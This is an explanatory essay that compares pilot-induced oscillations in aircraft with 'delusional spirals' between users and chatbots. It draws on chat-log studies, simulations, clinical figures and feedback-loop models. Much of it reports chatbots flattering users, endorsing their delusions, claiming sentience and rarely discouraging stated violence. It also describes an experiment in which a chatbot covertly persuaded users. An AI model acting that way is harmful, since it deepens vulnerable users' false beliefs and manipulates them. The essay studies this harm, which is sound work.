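A change in the stick's sensitivity can produce a cliff even without rate limiting. Designers often make an aircraft respond gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more strongly to large ones. In a National Research Council example, the response becomes three times as steep beyond a certain point. A pilot with a typical gain margin of 1.5 can work just below that point without trouble. If the pilot then moves the stick a third further, the total response doubles. Twice the response for one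 and a third times the movement means the average gain has risen by a factor of 1.5, which uses up the margin.

Klyde and colleagues list limits on actuator speed and uneven stick sensitivity among the known influences on PIO that the US military flying-qualities standard did not address. The standard also treated the influences it did cover separately, although a crash like this one comes from a combination of influences.

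### Why simulators missed it

After the crash, the review team tried to recreate the oscillation in simulations with and without pilots at the controls. The piloted simulations could not reproduce it, even though the team had the flight recording.

One reason is that a cliff needs several conditions at once. In the National Research Council's worked example, the pilot must already be flying at very high gain, with less than 20 degrees of lag to spare, the control surface must be close to its top speed, and then something has to require a little more. A pilot who is slightly more relaxed in the simulator than in the air may never meet all of these conditions there. Calculations by Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that two simulations with identical settings can end differently if one gets a larger disturbance. They argue that calculating directly where the two outcomes coexist is more reliable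 than running simulations and hoping to hit the right combination.

Engineers do sometimes find these problems in simulators. AGARD describes how a simulator that physically moves the pilot revealed a tendency to PIO in the Lavi fighter, partly from rate limiting during crosswind landings. Engineers dealt with it before the first flight, and the aircraft never had an oscillation. People also identified a potential problem with two other fighters, the YF-16 and the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, before flight trials, but nobody acted on it in time. An oscillation in a simulator therefore deserves to be taken seriously, although failing to reproduce one there is only weak evidence that an aircraft is safe.

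### Categories II and III

The National Research Council's Category II covers limits on how far a control surface can travel as well as how fast it can move. A speed limit adds lag, but it also keeps the oscillation from growing indefinitely, because a surface at its top speed can move only a limited distance in each cycle. Klyde describes Category II events as the most common severe PIOs. They are also fairly easy to analyse, since engineers can treat the aircraft as linear except for the known limit.

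Engineers have to analyse at least two loops in a Category III event, one before the change in behaviour and one after. The T-38 incident of 1960 is an example, because switching off the pitch stabiliser changed how the aircraft responded.

Pilots can also change how they fly without any change in the aircraft. Besides locking on to the rhythm, they may start responding to the forces on their body instead of the angle of the nose, or stop following a target and concentrate on avoiding a hazard. Klyde says Category III events are rare but always severe, and hard to generalise about because they depend on the details of each design.

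A change in an aircraft is often dangerous because the pilot doesn't know about it and keeps flying as if nothing had changed. An autopilot can make this worse by compensating for a problem until it hands over control. The National Research Council gives the example of an ATR 72 airliner that crashed at Roselawn, Illinois, in October 1994. Severe icing is thought to have degraded its roll control while the autopilot was flying. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots suddenly had to control an aircraft that handled in a way they had never experienced, and they could not regain stable flight.

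Real incidents do not always fit into one category. The YF-22's gain changed when the gear came up, which is typical of Category III, and its tail then moved at or near its maximum speed throughout the oscillation, as in Category II. The F-14 had a slow tail, and its pilot also switched from following the tanker to aiming at the basket. Listing everything that changed is more useful for prevention than deciding on the category.

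### When the motion doesn't swing back

The National Research Council's Category III also includes a small group of events that don't end in an oscillation. If delusional spirals are runaways, these events are their closest equivalent in aviation.

The best documented incident is the second Gripen accident, at a public display over Stockholm in 1993. The pilot rolled sharply to bring the wings level and accelerate past the crowd. This drove the control surfaces to the end of their travel and then to their top speed. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, which required still more from surfaces already at their limit.

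The Gripen's airframe is naturally unstable, and its flight computer keeps it steady with constant small corrections. The same surfaces control both pitch and roll. Once the roll commands had these surfaces moving at their maximum speed, the computer's corrections no longer had any effect. In Saab's analysis, the delay between the pilot's pitch command and the aircraft's response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800.

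The crossover model gives a rough estimate of the effect. With 0.2 seconds allowed for the pilot, the total delay rises from about 0.3 seconds to 1 second, and the largest stable gain falls from 5.2 to 1.6. A pilot in a demanding task typically flies at a gain of about 3.5, and would have to cut it by more than half within a second or two to stay stable. No pilot could be expected to do that in front of a crowd while the aircraft was not responding normally.

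The aircraft first oscillated in roll, then its nose pitched up steeply and it stayed out of control. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt. Letting go of the stick would not have reliably restored control, because this aircraft doesn't settle without its computer. Saab later added software filters to prevent a recurrence, FlightGlobal reports.

A Tornado fighter-bomber had a different kind of problem while flying close to the ground on autopilot. The pilot misinterpreted two of the autopilot's actions, switched it off and immediately countered them. The tail surfaces, which here too controlled both pitch and roll, reached their top speed. The control system gave priority to pitch, so it did not pass on the pilot's commands to stop a slow roll, though they may well have been correct. The pilot escaped only after searching the control panel for a switch, which took the pilot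 out of the control loop.

In these two cases, the pilot and the computer needed the same control surfaces, but in an accident at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, they used different ones and worked against each other. The pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the crew later engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to continue the approach. Instead, the autopilots adjusted the stabiliser to raise the nose while the pilot pushed the control column to lower it.

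While the pilot and the autopilot were both acting, their efforts roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft's motion gave little sign of how far out of balance it had become. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilot and added power, the stabiliser had moved so far that the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 78 knots and stalled at 1,800 feet, and the pilot could not recover it. The autopilot was set to do something different from what the pilot was trying to do, so each kept counteracting the other, which is enough to explain this without delay or rate limiting.

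The crash of an F-35A at Eglin Air Force Base in May 2020 suggests that conflicts of this kind continued after the first generations of fly-by-wire aircraft. *Air Force Blames F-35 Crash at Eglin on Excessive Landing Speed* (2020), a Military.com article, summarises the official investigation. The fighter landed too fast and bounced with its nose high. As the pilot tried to recover, his stick movements were out of step with the flight control system. The conflicting inputs led the system to build up a large command that kept pushing the nose down.

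When the pilot then tried to raise the nose and climb, the system was "saturated and unresponsive", and three seconds were not enough to cancel the command it had built up. The investigators' account doesn't show that a control surface had reached its top speed, so this may not strictly have been rate limiting. But as in the Gripen, the pilot's earlier corrections had left the aircraft unable to respond, in this case to the attempt to climb.

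## Do users and chatbots amplify each other's beliefs?

Chat logs record both sides of a conversation in order, much as flight recordings show what a pilot did with the stick and how the aircraft responded. Mehta and colleagues used chat logs to estimate how strongly, and for how long, the person and the chatbot each influence themselves and each other. They found that the chatbot's influence on itself did the most to keep delusions going. It is much less certain that chatbots cause delusions in people who would not otherwise have had them.

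### Nineteen people's chat logs

Some of the nineteen people in the study belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, and others joined through media contacts. They and their chatbots had written 390,447 messages. Ten of the nineteen mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and one mostly used GPT-5. For the other eight, the model is unknown.

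There were too many messages to read by hand, so a language model labelled each one as endorsing a delusion or not. A message counted if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypotheticals did not count. Many of the users believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient, and many believed in pseudoscientific theories with mystical elements. By these labels, users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of their messages and chatbots did so in 28.6 percent of theirs.

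The labels contain many errors. When the language model labelled a user's message delusional, a majority of the human raters agreed in only 67 percent of cases. The model also missed 20 percent of the user messages that the raters considered delusional. It did slightly better on chatbot messages. The raters often disagreed with one another too, because it can be hard to tell from a message whether someone means it.

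### Influence that builds up and fades

The statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. It keeps a running total for each of the four paths. A delusional message adds to the totals on the paths that lead from its writer, and each total shrinks by a fixed share every time the receiving speaker takes a turn:

new total = share kept × (old total + latest delusional messages)

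Two of these totals affect each speaker, one from the other party's messages and one from the speaker's own. The model multiplies each total by a strength and adds both to a baseline:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + strength × other party's total + strength × own total

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The half-life of a path is the number of turns the receiving speaker takes before half of the influence fades. All the totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

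| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | multiplies them by 3.5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | multiplies them by 1.7 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | multiplies them by 2.6 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | multiplies them by 2.1 |

The last column follows from the other two. The effect it shows is smaller than the strength of 5.68 suggests, because the model applies one turn of fading before the chatbot replies, which on that path removes more than three-quarters of the influence.

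For a typical participant, with no delusional messages so far, the chatbot has about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21 percent. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the user's chance of sending one from about 5 percent to 8 percent. But the user's influence fades so quickly that the chatbot's influence is larger by the third turn.

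The influence of delusional messages builds up when a new one arrives before the effect of the last has worn off. On average across all the logs, a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and the user's raised those odds by about a quarter. The user's own earlier delusional messages and the chatbot's each raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half. For a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages alone multiplied the odds by more than seven.

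Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. Once a chatbot has called a user's theory a breakthrough, for example, its later replies tend to be consistent with that. Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, which in this model corresponds to the two paths of influence between user and chatbot. If the estimates are right, a chatbot that stopped flattering its user halfway through a conversation could still sustain the delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies.

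### Does the chatbot really influence the user?

The simplest alternative is that chatbots echo delusional users without affecting them. To test this, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and fitted it again. This one-way version still let users' earlier messages influence their later ones, so comparing the two versions shows whether the chatbot's messages have any additional influence.

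Users and chatbots do amplify each other's beliefs. The standard statistic for comparing the two-way model with the model that lacks the extra path was 2,988, and it would typically be about 3 if the extra path made no difference. This is very good evidence that a link exists but poor evidence that it is large, because the logs contain about 181,000 user messages, and with that much data a small improvement is easy to detect. Per message, the two-way model gave what the user actually did a probability only about 0.8 percent higher, such as 50.4 percent instead of 50 percent.

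A link of this kind also may not be causal. The method is a version of Granger causality, which tests whether one series of events improves predictions of another made from that other series' own past. A real influence should pass this test, but a hidden common cause can pass it too. Suppose a user is becoming convinced of something and hints at it without saying it, so the message is labeled "not delusional". The chatbot picks up the hint and endorses the idea, and the user then states it outright. The chatbot's message predicted the user's next one, but the user may have been about to say it anyway.

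The labelling could also create part of the link. The language model labelled each message using the three before it as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

In the F-14 tests, engineers could compare the same aircraft with a fast tail and a slow one. The equivalent experiment would give some vulnerable people chatbots that endorse their delusions and others chatbots that don't, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. The logs also contain no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The model has no separate term for a chatbot's refusals and corrections, so it can't show whether disagreeing would have helped.

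### What the chatbots wrote

Moore and colleagues, who were largely the same team, coded 391,562 messages, also from nineteen people, for 28 kinds of content. The two datasets overlap almost completely, so this study adds detail to the first but does not independently confirm it.

Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. They often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and added that it was unique and had huge implications. In one conversation, a user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might count against its being sentient, and the chatbot called this a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy. The reply amplified the user's idea by making a bigger claim than the user had.

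The study's overall figure for sycophancy is less informative. Moore and colleagues report it as more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one part of the paper and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures include summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations.

Affection was also part of the feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This may be because engaged users write more messages of every kind, including romantic ones, but a longer conversation does leave more turns for the user's and chatbot's influence on each other to build up.

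Chatbots often failed to push back even when the danger was obvious. Users expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged the violence in only about 17 percent of them.

Everyone in these logs had already come to harm, so it's hard to know how typical their conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a wider range of real conversations with an AI assistant. In the groups of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the assistant distorted it mostly by validating what the user already believed, and less by inventing things. Users most often sought out and built on these distortions, and in most of the groups the conversations escalated as they went on. These were still the worst conversations from a larger set, but their users hadn't come forward as victims.

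### Simulated conversations

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating the user. Dohnány and colleagues did this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old. One copy of the model played a worker with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The worker began every conversation by worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. The two talked for ten turns, and a third copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

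Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid message from the other. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, after controlling for each side's previous score. The user's immediate effect on the chatbot was larger than the chatbot's on the user, as it was in the logs.

This early test shows only that the loop can form. The researchers told one copy of the model to be paranoid and, in some conversations, told the other to encourage it. The same model also did the scoring. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about how people think. Newer models may also respond differently. In later simulations, GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

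### The older explanation

People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A paper from 1919 described a delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Radio, television and the internet later featured in delusions too, shaping what people believed without necessarily making them ill. Someone who became psychotic in 2025 might well have fixed on a chatbot for the same reason. The chat logs would then include the chatbot agreeing with the delusions, even though the illness would have developed without it.

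This explains the content of the delusions well, but it doesn't account for a difference between radios and chatbots. A radio broadcast is the same whatever the listener believes, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just said. A user and a chatbot could therefore form a feedback loop that amplifies a delusion, though something else may have started it.

Individual cases rarely show whether a user and a chatbot amplified each other's beliefs, because other possible causes are usually present. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical professional who started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit". She wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her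 that it could never replace him. Sleep loss, grief and the chatbot may all have contributed, and the idea of a digital brother seems to have come from her. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, drugs had set off the episode.

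Heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom of mental illness rather than a cause. A person in a manic state sleeps little and talks a lot, and a chatbot is available at any hour. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

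University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* takes a position in between, suggesting that a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new trigger for psychosis in people who are already vulnerable. Psychosis often starts when something like a strong drug, a breakup or a bereavement affects such a person. The trigger explanation seems the most plausible reading of the cases so far. It resembles the aviation finding that a severe oscillation usually needs both a loop that is already close to instability and something to set it off.

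### How common are these cases?

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides the best clinical figure. It covers 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A keyword search of their notes from December 2022 to April 2026 found those that mentioned AI, and two raters then read the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or about one in 7,700 of the people whose records were searched.

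Seventeen of the 28 (61 percent) were having a first episode of psychosis. The same was true of 3 of the 17 psychotic patients (18 percent) who had used chatbots only for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes, and 8 of the 28 (29 percent) who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

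Most of these patients had a psychiatric history, so their cases are weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. They made these judgements from doctors' notes, using categories that nobody has clinically validated.

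The 0.013 percent figure is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. A Danish study has the same problem, because doctors there do not routinely ask patients about their use of technology, as PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains. The study found harmful effects from chatbot use in 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 0.07 percent, though these effects included suicidality and self-harm as well as delusions.

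In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate would amount to about 560,000 people a week.

Bergson and colleagues' estimate measures something different from OpenAI's, though they describe the two as converging. Theirs counts patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, over more than three years. OpenAI's counts users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, and many of those users would have had the symptoms without ChatGPT. The cases Bergson and colleagues counted are a very small share of patients, but even a very small share of users could be a great many people. Nobody knows how many of those users became ill, or more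 ill, because of a chatbot.

These rates may also have changed. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, which had a documented sycophancy problem, although more people were also using chatbots by then. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent, by OpenAI's own standard.

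### Experiments with ordinary users

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they can test whether chatbots shift ordinary opinions. The longest such test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

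In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open one was 0.36.

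The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But this limited exposure can't fully explain the small effect. Adjusting for the people whom the message never reached only doubled the effect, to 0.068. And people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, yet their opinions changed no more.

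This is good evidence against the worry that a slight, hidden bias in a chatbot will gradually change what its users think. It is weaker evidence about delusional spirals, because the covert chatbot argued against its users on a subject that most of them hardly ever mentioned. In a delusional spiral, the user raises the same subject day after day and the chatbot agrees at length.

Experiments on agreement are more directly relevant, and their results are mixed. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. They made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make people more confident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale after they discussed a topic with a chatbot, but the increase did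 not differ significantly between flattering and objective chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophantic chatbots did raise users' confidence.

The results may be weak partly because the conversations were so short. Discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* averaged 3.4 exchanges, while some of the people in the delusion logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. The participants were also ordinary users, and few were probably as vulnerable as the people in the logs. If agreement mainly harms a small minority, an average over ordinary users will hardly show the harm.

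### Can small effects add up over weeks?

Clinicians describe the process as slow. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. The F-14, by contrast, went from flying well to oscillating violently within seconds.

The half-lives in the logs are far too short for a single message to explain a drift of weeks. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest, but only about 6 percent of a message's effect is left after ten turns. Influence can build up only if the chatbot keeps endorsing delusions, which the chatbots in the logs did about once every 3.5 messages on average. At that spacing, almost 40 percent of the effect on the chatbot's own replies remains when the next endorsement arrives, but only about 5 percent of the direct effect on the user does. The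 chatbot's direct influence on the user therefore accumulates only when endorsements come close together.

The covert persuasion experiment is consistent with this. Participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, and weekly surveys showed no growing effect. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because the groups depend on what participants chose to talk about, but it is what we would expect if the effect of a passing mention wears off within days.

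A longer discussion can have a larger lasting effect. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and still 0.101 three weeks later. Conversations like this every evening could plausibly add up to a large change in belief, though no experiment has tested this with a belief the user already held.

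The belief also has to carry over from one conversation to the next. Mehta and colleagues reset every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so their estimates can't show how much carries over. The belief can persist most obviously in the user's memory, but users can also carry over the chatbot's side. One of the nineteen users asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted it into one new conversation after another, and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually said that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

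Other people might ordinarily interrupt this process by disagreeing, but long use of a flattering chatbot may make their company less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The finding in the title is about relationships, not beliefs, but a user who finds friends more tiring to talk to is likely to hear fewer objections.

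## Is a delusional spiral an oscillation or a runaway?

On the evidence so far, a delusional spiral is a runaway. In a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), the pilot opposes each error too late. In a spiral, the user and the chatbot both support the false belief instead of opposing it, so the error can grow even if neither responds late.

Whether a delusional spiral is an oscillation or a runaway affects which cures are worth trying, because loop gain alone, not delay, determines whether a purely reinforcing loop runs away. The main objection is that real conversations also contain doubt and disagreement, which could make delay matter.

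### Why delay can't destabilise a reinforcing loop

Suppose x is how far a user's belief has risen above its usual level. Part of it persists from one round of conversation to the next, and part comes back through the chatbot, d rounds late:

next x = a × (current x) + b × (x from d rounds ago)

In a reinforcing loop, neither a nor b is negative. Here a + b is the total share that comes back.

If a + b is less than 1, the belief returns to its usual level however long the delay is. The next value of x, and every value after it, is at most a + b times the largest value in the last d + 1 rounds. After another d + 1 rounds, every value in the window is therefore at most a + b times the old maximum, and the same argument applies again. If a + b is more than 1, a belief that has been raised for d + 1 rounds keeps growing. The delay affects how long the belief takes to return or grow, but not which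 it does.

The growth is also steady. Contributions from different rounds all add up in a steady rise but partly cancel in a swing, because x is above its usual level for part of the cycle and below it for the rest. A swing therefore can't grow faster than a steady rise, and it grows more slowly if any of the belief persists by itself from round to round. As the loop gain increases, steady growth is the first instability to appear.

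For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, a belief with no delay grows by 10 percent a round and doubles in about 7 rounds. With a five-round delay, it takes about 27 rounds to double. If b is 0.4, the belief dies away whatever the delay. By contrast, a five-round delay made moderate corrections unstable in the correcting loop of language models described earlier.

Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2014), in *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems*, prove this for any number of quantities that reinforce one another. Their proof holds even if the delays vary or grow without limit, as long as old information eventually drops out. They call the result surprising because the stability of most systems does depend on delay.

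Those equations are linear, so they don't account for the fact that confidence can't rise above 100 percent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on linearity. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014), by the same three authors, covers nonlinear systems in which an increase in one quantity never pushes another down. One of its examples has three resting states, meaning levels at which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. Two of them are stable, and they remain stable when the delay keeps changing.

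Biologists have a more general rule, which René Thomas conjectured in 1981. A system needs at least one correcting loop to have a stable oscillation, and at least one reinforcing loop to have more than one resting state (*Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks*, 2007). Christophe Soulé proved the part about resting states in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*. So if a user's belief did swing back and forth indefinitely, we should look for something in the conversation that opposes it.

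### The loop gain in the chat logs

Judging by the chat logs from the nineteen users, the loop seems to be reinforcing. Mehta and colleagues used a method that could give a negative value for any of the four influences, but all four averages were clearly positive.

The logs also contain weaker evidence against an oscillation, in which strong influence would give way to weak influence half a cycle later. When the chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high for at least 17 of the chatbot's messages. Its influence on the user stayed high for at least 9 of the user's messages. This evidence is weak because the statistical model carries influence over from turn to turn, which builds in some persistence, and because a slower oscillation would not show up.

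Mehta and colleagues did not calculate a loop gain, but we can estimate one from their published averages. The calculations below are our own and assume that the user and the chatbot each write one message per exchange.

First we need the total effect of each path. Suppose a speaker endorses the delusion in a steady share of messages. The influence on a path then levels off at that share times the path's long-run weight:

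long-run weight = β / (e^λ − 1)

β is the strength of the path and λ is the rate at which its influence fades per turn.

| Path | Strength β | Fading rate λ | Long-run weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 3.00 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 4.03 |

The chatbot's influence on itself has the largest long-run weight, even though it is much weaker than the user's influence on the chatbot.

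Next we need the resting rates, which are the shares of messages endorsing the delusion that would sustain themselves. They have to satisfy two equations at once:

log-odds of the user's rate = −2.98 + 0.92 × chatbot's rate + 3.00 × user's rate

log-odds of the chatbot's rate = −2.57 + 1.61 × user's rate + 4.03 × chatbot's rate

The only solution is about 6 percent for the user and 12 percent for the chatbot.

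The loop gain determines what happens if something pushes the rates above this level. One extra endorsement from the chatbot leads directly to about 0.43 more from the chatbot over its later turns and about 0.06 more from the user. One extra endorsement from the user leads to about 0.18 more from the user and 0.17 from the chatbot. These endorsements lead to others in turn, but each generation is only about 0.47 times as large as the last, so the disturbance dies out.

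The same calculation shows what would happen if one of the paths changed:

| Case | User's resting rate | Chatbot's resting rate | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimates | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |
| Chatbot's influence on itself halved | 6% | 9% | 0.26 |
| Chatbot's influence on user removed | 6% | 12% | 0.42 |

Halving the chatbot's influence on itself nearly halves the loop gain. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user barely changes it, because the chatbot can still reinforce itself. But the user would be much better protected, since nothing the chatbot wrote would affect them. A safeguard should therefore be judged on more than how far it lowers the loop gain.

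We should treat the value of 0.47 with caution, because both the users and the chatbots in the logs endorsed delusions at more than double these resting rates. One reason for the gap is that people differ, and a few very heavy users can account for a large share of the messages. Another is that the calculation uses average rates, but real endorsements come in clusters that build on one another.

Conversations are also often too short to settle. Moore and colleagues report a median length of 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. The nineteen users in the logs are not typical, and if something else drove both sides' messages, the true loop gain could be lower.

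### Two resting states

The average loop is stable, but a small change can give it two resting states. The strength of the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.25 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If we raise it by one standard deviation, to 1.65, and leave everything else at its average, the chatbot can settle into endorsing the delusion in either about 19 percent or about 94 percent of its messages.

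The dividing line is at about 30 percent. The chatbot drifts back to the lower state when it is below that line and up to the higher state when it is above it. Because each message either endorses the delusion or doesn't, a single endorsement is enough to move the chatbot from the lower state over the line. Returning from the higher state would take at least five messages in a row without an endorsement.

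These figures are sensitive to the estimates. Two resting states exist only if the strength is between about 1.43 and 1.68. Below that range only the lower state exists, and above it only the higher one. The estimated strength of 1.65 is close to the top of the range, so if the true value is slightly higher, the lower state could not exist.

An average user does not enter a runaway spiral with this chatbot. In the higher state, the chatbot endorses the delusion 94 percent of the time, but the user does so in only about 16 percent of messages, up from 7 percent in the lower state. If the user's influence on themselves is also one standard deviation above average, the rates in the higher state are about 80 percent for the user and 98 percent for the chatbot. So a spiral in which both nearly always endorse the delusion may need a user and a chatbot that are both unusually self-reinforcing.

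In a theoretical model by Ghosh and colleagues, the user's belief has two resting states. The model's loop gain is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so removing either one breaks the loop. A second force pulls the user back towards being undecided. If the loop is weaker than this pull, the user settles into being undecided. If it is stronger, the undecided state becomes unstable and the belief moves towards one side or the other.

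We can calculate from the paper's equations that if the loop gain is twice the threshold and such a user has no initial leaning, their confidence in the false belief settles at about 10 or 90 percent. A runaway can therefore stop short of complete certainty, at the point where the pull back towards doubt balances the chatbot's support.

In this model, as steady outside evidence against the belief gets stronger, the deluded user's confidence falls gradually from 90 percent to about 79 percent. With slightly stronger evidence, the delusional resting state disappears and the user moves all the way to the accurate view. The user stays there even if the evidence then stops. A friend who presents good evidence and sees confidence fall only a little might conclude that evidence doesn't work, when somewhat more would have been enough.

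The evidence has to be independent of what the user believes. Ghosh and colleagues also model a chatbot that reports only real information but selects it to suit the user. Its sources then add to the feedback and strengthen the trap. No one has fitted this model to real conversations, so we can't use it to estimate how much evidence a particular person would need.

### A runaway with a perfectly rational user

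To test whether a user has to be gullible or ill to fall into this kind of loop, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told.

The user starts 50 percent confident in each of two answers, one true and one false. Each round follows the four steps described earlier, and she voices each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of supporting the true answer and a 40 percent chance of supporting the false one. In some replies it is sycophantic, which means it says whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. In the others it reports one of the two facts at random. The user treats every reply as impartial.

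Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 1.5, so she reaches the 99 percent threshold for a catastrophic spiral once she has heard 12 more replies for that answer than against it.

The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. At 100 percent, they happened in half of the conversations, because the replies then contain no information about the truth and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

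Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented replies at random instead of agreeing with the user. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. The random chatbot's replies didn't depend on the user's opinion, so an early mistake didn't make supportive replies more likely. This is good evidence that the spirals in the model come from the feedback loop as well as from bad information.

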